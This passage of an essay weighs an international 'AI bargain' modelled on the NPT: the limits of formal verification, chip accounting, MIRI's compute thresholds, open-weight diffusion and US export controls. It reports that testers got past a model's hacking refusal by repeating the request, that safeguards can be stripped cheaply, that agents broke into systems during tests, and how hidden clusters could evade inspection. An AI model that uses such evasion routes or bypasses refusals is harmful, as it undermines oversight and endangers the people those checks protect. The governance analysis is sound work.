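A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. Claude proved that 239 particular routes into the libraries cannot lead to a crash on a modelled computer that runs a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs don't rule out other bugs, such as a library giving the wrong answer without crashing.

Donaldson warns that no checker can detect a mistaken specification, and Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to shift to writing correct specifications as proofs become easier to produce. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal verification company Galois, points out that there is often no specification at all.

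Donaldson has seen how hard it is to write a formal specification. His group built a mathematical model of some rules in SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors, and compared it with the written rules, several sets of tests, a program that checks whether code is valid, and the judgement of experts from Google. Each disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of these. The group eventually found a simpler way to state the rules, which was adopted into the official specification. SPIR-V was a language that people had designed and documented, whereas a rule about what counts as harming someone would have no official text to compare it with.

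Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, a verifier can only prove things about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. To prove anything about outcomes, such as whether a person gets hurt, it also needs a model of what the outputs will cause. Nearly all the successes of 2026 are proofs about inputs and outputs. The "world" in those proofs is a processor and an operating system, whose makers published manuals. A power grid is harder to model but follows known physics. An agent that negotiates contracts acts on people, and nobody has a mathematical model of people that would support a proof.

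*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this objection by comparing guaranteed safe AI with the models structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want to add a formal definition of safety and obtain very strong guarantees from it, which goes far beyond present engineering.

One proponent replied in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, rather than build a system first and then look for a proof. For example, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but this is no great obstacle in practice because programmers can write programs that obviously stop. The proponent accepted that moving from today's technology to provably safe replacements would be very hard and might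 lead to deaths.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some ways to manage an imperfect world model or specification. The model can be deliberately pessimistic, allowing for more bad outcomes than can really happen. Engineers can use several specifications at once in case one is wrong. They can also define harm for a particular setting, such as with a rule that a warehouse robot must stop whenever a person comes within two metres, which requires no general theory of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

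These replies are convincing for systems with a narrow job but not for general agents, because the usual way to make proofs about a system possible is to restrict what it does and where. Those restrictions are acceptable in a bargain that offers bounded AI as its reward, but they mean that verified AI isn't a direct substitute for the agents that countries would give up.

Developers and governments still rely mostly on behavioural tests to judge whether general agents are safe. *Position* (2026) argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands, and that commercial and national competition rewards this superficial evidence over an understanding of how models work. If the paper is right, no general agent has yet been verified as safe, so a promise to forgo unverified agents would currently rule out all of them.

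### What a country would give up

Giving up nuclear weapons did not reduce a country's electricity supply. Apart from abandoned proposals to dig canals with nuclear explosions, the weapons had no civilian value. Giving up a general-purpose AI agent could mean losing economic benefits, because the agent may be the most productive machine its owner could have.

The Remote Labor Index gives a sense of how productive AI agents are. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

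Hardly any of this work has a mathematical specification. People judge an animation, for example, by watching it. A party that accepted only AI with a formal guarantee would therefore lose nearly all the value the index measures.

It would lose much less if the bargain also allowed bounded tools. A model could draft the plans for a house while an architect approved each stage, which would be slower and more expensive than letting the agent work alone but still far quicker than working without AI. The index covers only freelance projects that can be done on a computer, so it doesn't measure a share of the whole economy. It also isn't obvious that every agent in the test would be forbidden. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI, but a treaty against any system able to pursue a loosely worded goal unsupervised would ban most of these agents.

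Some benefits of AI can be checked without a general theory of safety. A new drug has to pass clinical trials whether a chemist or an AI designed it. Verified software may be worth even more, because its value rises as AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software. A country that expected its rivals to have capable hacking agents would want provably sound software in its banks, hospitals and power stations, and that software would not help it build its own agents.

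Dalrymple's simple model required verified systems to deliver more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value while the parties waited. Nobody has measured that share. It is probably well above 5 per cent today if bounded tools count, but probably below that threshold if only systems with formal guarantees do, since those guarantees cover little beyond software and mathematics. Verified AI must also deliver more value to maintain the same share as unconstrained agents improve. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

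Some countries would lose more than others. A country that was never going to build frontier agents would mainly lose the chance to rent them, and verified software and medical designs might be fair compensation. The leading developers would give up the product their revenue increasingly depends on. The nuclear powers never faced an equivalent loss, because the NPT let them both keep their weapons and sell reactors.

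### Treating a general-purpose technology like a weapon

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, objects that AI is too general-purpose to be compared with nuclear technology. It argues that nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important use in world politics, the bomb, and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. It adds that AI is not itself a weapon, and that although AI might help someone make one, so would a physics doctorate, which governments don't regulate like a weapon.

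The commentary adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with performance, so there is no single point at which a country has acquired it. The commentary recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models, and warns that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures.

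This is a strong argument against treating all AI as a weapon, but a weaker one against the AI bargain, which would leave most AI alone and restrict one way of building and using it. The peaceful-use bargain was also an attempt to separate a technology's ordinary uses from its military one.

Chemistry offers a better precedent than uranium for separating safe AI from dangerous AI. It is as general-purpose as any technology, yet governments agreed on a treaty against its worst use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities suit that purpose. It can therefore allow chlorine for water treatment and ban it in bombs without defining a weapons-grade level of chlorine. An AI agreement could similarly define a forbidden agent by its abilities, its permissions and the lack of human control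 over it.

The chemical treaty also shows the weakness of a rule based on purpose. Syria joined it in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile of nerve agents, but international investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. Inspectors can't confiscate all the chlorine in a country, and they couldn't remove every general-purpose model either. People can also switch a model from permitted to forbidden use faster than they can switch chlorine.

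The point about gradual value is harder to answer. Enrichment is gradual too, but enriching uranium from 5 per cent to 20 does little for a country's electricity supply. With AI, each additional permission makes the system more useful. A company that lets its AI draft payments will want to let it send small ones, and then larger ones. Even parties to an AI bargain with no wish to build anything dangerous would feel this temptation every day.

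The commentary concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage and so have the all-or-nothing effect of the bomb, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of an AI bargain worry about that case in particular. The commentary, written in mid-2025, also left open whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real danger or a hypothetical one. The break-ins that Taylor describes a year later are a different and real danger, since they happened during tests in which no one set out to make a weapon. Aviation-style standards could address some of that risk by requiring proof of confinement before anyone gives an agent access to the internet, and a government could adopt such a rule without accepting the nuclear comparison.

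## Whether compliance can be checked without a scarce material

A government that requires its companies to prove confinement can send officials to check. Under an AI bargain, it would also need to know what laboratories in rival countries were doing. The IAEA has dealt with the nuclear version of this problem for more than half a century, mainly by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium.

### Accounts for plutonium

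Safeguards begin when a non-nuclear-weapon state declares to the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are, how they are laid out and how much material each one holds. Operators keep running accounts of the material, and inspectors check those accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything on each visit. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

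Inspectors can't track every gram of nuclear material, so they work with a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The physicist Ed Lyman, whom Moore (2025) quotes in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, describes it as about enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Some critics think the figures are much too high. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US campaign group, proposed cutting both by a factor of about eight.

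The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore check a material more often if it can be converted faster. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives typical intervals of one, three or twelve months between inspections.

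At the end of each accounting period, inspectors check a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships out 410. Its books should show 40 kilograms. If the operator measures what is left and finds 37, three kilograms are unaccounted for.

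A gap in the accounts may mean that material is missing or that the measurements are slightly wrong. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent at this type of plant, or about 4 kilograms of the 400 that came in. A gap of 3 kilograms is unremarkable, and a gap of 8 would be suspicious but not conclusive. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, the same 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show that nobody had taken a bomb's worth, so inspectors also need the seals, the cameras and more frequent checks.

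### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that it had also been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of it was close to the sites the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress. A state could account correctly for all its declared material while working on a bomb in an undeclared building.

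The standard safeguards agreement was not designed to find such buildings. Baker reports several explanations from experts, including that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to spot secret plants and report them. The same type of agreement failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. It worked better in North Korea, where inspectors found in 1992 that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

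In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports on nuclear-related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may ask to wipe surfaces almost anywhere in the country and test for particles of uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is voluntary, and many NPT members have not adopted it.

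Proving that a country has no secret sites is much harder than checking its declared sites, even with a radioactive material to trace. Baker found no case up to 2023 in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard agreement. He also knew of no state that had tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it, so the protocol has had little testing. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared material or activities.

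### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement involve counting specialised AI chips instead of uranium. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An accurate inventory should therefore balance exactly, with no measurement error that could conceal missing chips.

Advanced chips come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three firms make the special memory the processors need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

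Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Their size is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs far more cooling equipment than most buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned building.

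Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. They conclude that if a state tried hard to hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, nobody could be sure of finding it.

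Chips also have far more ordinary uses than separated plutonium, so owning thousands of them is not suspicious in itself. But the greatest difference is that chips do not show what they have computed. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, and uranium leaves particles behind, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last week looks just like one that forecast the weather. Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, whereas training a forbidden model uses up no chips and produces a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors can count chips to learn what a country could do, but they also need a way to learn what the chips are doing.

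### MIRI's thresholds

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets unusually precise rules, limiting training to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³. A developer needs written approval for any training above 10²² from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who also check that the training uses only permitted methods.

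Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would register the location, type and number of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available. States would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

The two sets of rules fit together because a cluster small enough to escape registration should be too slow to break the training limit. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Suppose the owner uses 8-bit numbers, keeps the chips running day and night and gets half their theoretical speed. The largest unregistered cluster then performs

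16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the time needed to reach it.

| Operations | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor training above this | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of existing models above this | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | No training at all above this | 2 years |

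All these times would double with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues give the first and last figures and reasonably consider two years long enough to make cheating impractical. The middle figure is less reassuring because many powerful models have open weights, and an unregistered cluster could reach the limit on retraining them in about ten weeks.

Finding a cluster that had grown past 16 chips would also be hard. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they use as much power per chip as a large data centre, they need about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles. Scher and colleagues accept that this threshold would be difficult to enforce, but they chose it partly because lower ones would be even less feasible. They rely on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police as well as inspectors.

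Registered data centres pose the opposite problem, because they are easy to find but fast. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 28 hours. The IAEA can visit a plutonium store once a month and rely on seals and cameras in between, since the state would need at least a week to make bomb components. An AI inspector who came once a month could miss more than twenty forbidden training runs. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring, and requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

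A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A secret centre with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. But that limit would also allow a thousand times as much training computation as MIRI's, and nobody knows how much is dangerous.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

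Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but a limit on computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 10²⁴ limit would quickly become ineffective.

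| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, someone could train, without anyone's approval, a model as capable as the best the agreement originally allowed. Progress may also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

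*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the limit as algorithms improve. An expert panel would meet regularly and could cut the limit whenever a model matched earlier results with less computation. This would keep the rule up to date, but each cut would mean that smaller clusters had become dangerous, and inspectors struggle to find those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of the system did.

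MIRI's answer is to slow algorithmic progress. Its draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspectors would find an idea for a better algorithm even harder to detect than a small cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centres. The checks could still stop a developer from using the results on monitored chips, which would probably include those in all the largest clusters.

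### Models that already exist

The AI bargain is meant to restrain general agents, but a limit on training would only restrict the creation of new models. As of mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's draft restricts methods that change a model's weights but explicitly exempts those that do not, such as prompting, so it would not stop people from turning these models into agents.

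Scher and colleagues made this choice because they consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. With the algorithms of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a model did. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train large models. But slow connections would not help inspectors distinguish an agent breaking into a company's computers from a chatbot helping with homework.

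In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The break-ins that Taylor describes show that this judgement is already out of date. If a treaty took effect now, those systems would already have been trained.

AI companies monitor how customers use their models, for example to catch attempts to design biological weapons. A treaty could require such monitoring, but it would not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. This is a serious gap for the AI bargain, because a country could keep every promise about training and still operate unverified agents.

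### Lessons Baker drew in 2023

In a 2023 study, Baker was fairly optimistic about verification, though only for rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. For example, governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear power plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their missiles. His rough calculations suggested that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspection, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

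He thought governments should start early with a limited system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear arrangements all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected individual research reactors before it inspected whole countries, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

Baker also notes that other countries feared inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States and China could make a similar offer for their commercial data centres, though it would be a bigger concession because those centres contain their most valuable models.

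His optimism depended on someone inventing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. It also assumed that people could not get around the rules by using ordinary computer chips, an assumption that becomes less likely to hold as algorithms improve.

### Which methods exist

Researchers have since worked out in much more detail what inspectors could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of chips. Three depend on technology. Chips could record what they ran. Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the traffic and check it against what the owner declared. Inspectors could also install power meters to estimate how much computing took place, then rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the owner's account is true and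 complete. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

The method with power meters is the closest AI equivalent of a material balance. Inspectors would estimate the total computation and subtract the work the owner can account for. As at a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error in the total could hide a significant amount. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. An error of 1 per cent would be 2.6 × 10²³ operations, more than twice what MIRI would allow for retraining an existing model. Inspectors would therefore need to use several methods at once, as they do for plutonium.

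| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Established |
| Remote video inspection | The same, with less certainty | Fairly well established |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use, but unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Used in arms control, with uncertain effectiveness |
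| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | New |
| Records kept by the chip | What the chip ran | Some security features are common, but not yet secure enough for this use |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Design |
| Power meters and rerun samples | Whether the declared work is complete | Design, with unsolved problems |

The ratings for inspection, video and timing come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which also suggests that export controls could be used to test methods a later treaty would need. Timing can limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip whose reply reaches a trusted server within ten milliseconds of a request is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That could help expose smuggling, but it would not show what the smuggler was computing.

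Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, and think states could eventually verify large-scale use of chips with confidence. But they warn that cheats could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not apply to someone running a few agents on a small cluster.

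Researchers are now working on some of the missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, aims to record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Rivals would face this problem immediately, because neither the United States nor China would trust a monitoring device containing the other's processors.

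It is hard to say when such methods will be ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state were two to five years away. Writing more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. In the meantime, they propose stationing inspectors in data centres.

Even perfect monitoring would only show whether a country had followed the technical rules. Baker and colleagues stress that someone still has to work out which rules make AI safe.

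Checking that chips are switched off is much simpler than checking how running chips are used. An inspector can cut the power to a building and make sure nobody restores it, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Shutdown would suit a treaty meant only to stop AI. But the AI bargain also includes useful AI for its members, so many of the chips would have to stay on, and inspectors would need monitoring methods that engineers have yet to finish.

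## Whether AI benefits can be withheld from those who refuse

Inspection can expose a country that breaks an AI bargain, but the country first needs a reason to join. An offer of AI benefits provides that reason only if countries that refuse can't get the benefits elsewhere. In the 1970s, a country that wanted a reactor had only a handful of possible suppliers, whereas today it can download a capable AI model without promising anything.

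### How far behind the free models are

The most capable AI models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and sell access. Open-weight models are some months behind. This gap roughly measures what a country would lose if suppliers denied it access to the best models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones as of 3 December. He took the leading open-weight models' scores on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

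Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models in the first part of 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a lag of about 4.4 months means the best closed models can complete tasks roughly 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

These figures may overstate how well open models perform, because developers can train on the questions in public tests. *How far behind are open models*, from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The longer gap is probably closer to what a customer would notice in real work. But some testers relied on outside companies to run the open models, and faults in those services could have exaggerated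 that gap.

It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it had grown since January 2025. For hacking, however, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On any of these estimates, a country that refused an AI bargain could have today's best abilities within a year, as long as developers kept publishing their weights.

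### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models have spread even in the United States, which has the best closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. In their report of 20 November, the committees' Republican chairs concluded that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

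IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

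A developer in that position cannot cancel a contract or cut off a subscription, but it can stop publishing new models. The chairs point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A company might therefore depend on future versions even though nobody can take away its current copy.

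The chairs' report makes twelve recommendations, including that the United States build competitive open-weight models of its own and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Building open-weight models may be good industrial policy, but it would leave the United States with less to offer in an AI bargain, because Washington can no longer trade a capable model for restraint once an American company has published it.

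### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the controls that come with remote access, as AISI notes.

A model's weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Someone with a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download it in a little over an hour. The weights would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. Such a server is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would require states to register.

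Safeguards trained into the model are also easy to remove or bypass. The House chairs report that anyone can strip them from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

A government could ban a published model, but it would have difficulty finding the copies in use. Users can retrain a model, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

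### Copying a model through its answers

Closed models also leak some of their abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model (the student) on answers collected from a stronger one (the teacher). This works without the teacher's weights ever leaving its owner's computers. The student learns most from full worked solutions, because they show a method as well as a result. If the developer can also see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, the student can learn from the alternatives too, but companies that sell access usually hide most of these probabilities.

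Suppliers can limit how many questions each customer asks, but a rival can get around the limit by opening more accounts. At 200 answers per account per day, a rival with 5,000 accounts could collect a million answers a day. The House chairs cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. This is a serious weakness, because remote access is otherwise one of the safer ways to deliver AI benefits. To enforce its limits, a supplier would need to know who its customers were.

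Distillation has limits. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, though ahead of earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This makes sense if American companies block the most dangerous hacking requests, because a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples to copy.

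The House chairs give a more worrying example. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in alarm about Chinese rivals, but an independent estimate is similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

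### What chip controls have prevented

Chips are the strongest remaining means of denial. In the podcast *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe explained that data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, whereas ASML's chipmaking machines are extremely hard to reproduce. Japanese companies had long experience with the previous generation of these machines and helped develop the new ones, but failed to build their own.

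The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The first rules applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. It could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year, until the United States tightened the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Smugglers brought other chips into China.

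The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026. OpenAI used perhaps eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5, which had scored 150 the previous August, though Epoch describes its computation figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Better algorithms probably explain much of the difference in computation, and distillation may explain some of it.

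But the controls may well have helped keep China from taking the lead. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This is only suggestive, because American companies were ahead before the controls and have had more money to spend. More direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money.

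### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. For example, the company sent its data to a centre in Malaysia, trained its model there and downloaded the weights, without bringing any of the chips into China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Data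 centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 counts for about 990 × 16, or 15,840 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Suppose a company rents that many and, as in the earlier calculations, uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chips' theoretical speed.

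| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The limit in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 15 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 years |

The rule still lets a Chinese company rent enough chips to train a model like Kimi K2.5, but it makes competing at the frontier much harder. Companies might try to rent smaller amounts from several data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together, and training one model across unlinked centres would be slow.

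The same rule removed an export classification that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 to control AI model weights, even as the United States tightened its control of chips.

### Slower rivals and self-sufficient ones

It is too early to measure the November rule's effects. Liang said his company was shorter of chips than of money. If the same is true of other Chinese developers, losing rented chips should slow them down.

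There is also evidence that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. O'Keefe noted that heavily subsidized Chinese manufacturers had unexpectedly made fairly advanced chips with older machines. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the US had agreed to let them import. A supplier has little leverage over a government that will forgo imports to build its own industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restrictions on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further.

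A chip shortage probably slows Chinese developers now, while the prospect of future shortages probably makes a domestic chip industry more valuable to them. Iran similarly came to value domestic nuclear production more when its foreign suppliers pulled out. If the United States wants to trade chips for restraint, it will probably get better terms before China can make enough good chips itself.

Countries between the two powers can also turn to open models if they are denied access. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, one of the rule's purposes was to create leverage for deals with individual countries. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned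 that the rule could push middle-tier countries towards open models and gradually away from American influence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

None of these controls amounts to an AI bargain. The United States withholds chips from China to preserve a military and economic lead, and has not offered to supply them if China gives up unverified general agents. Withholding a benefit gives a country a reason to accept restraint only if the country would receive the benefit by accepting.

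### Stolen centrifuge designs

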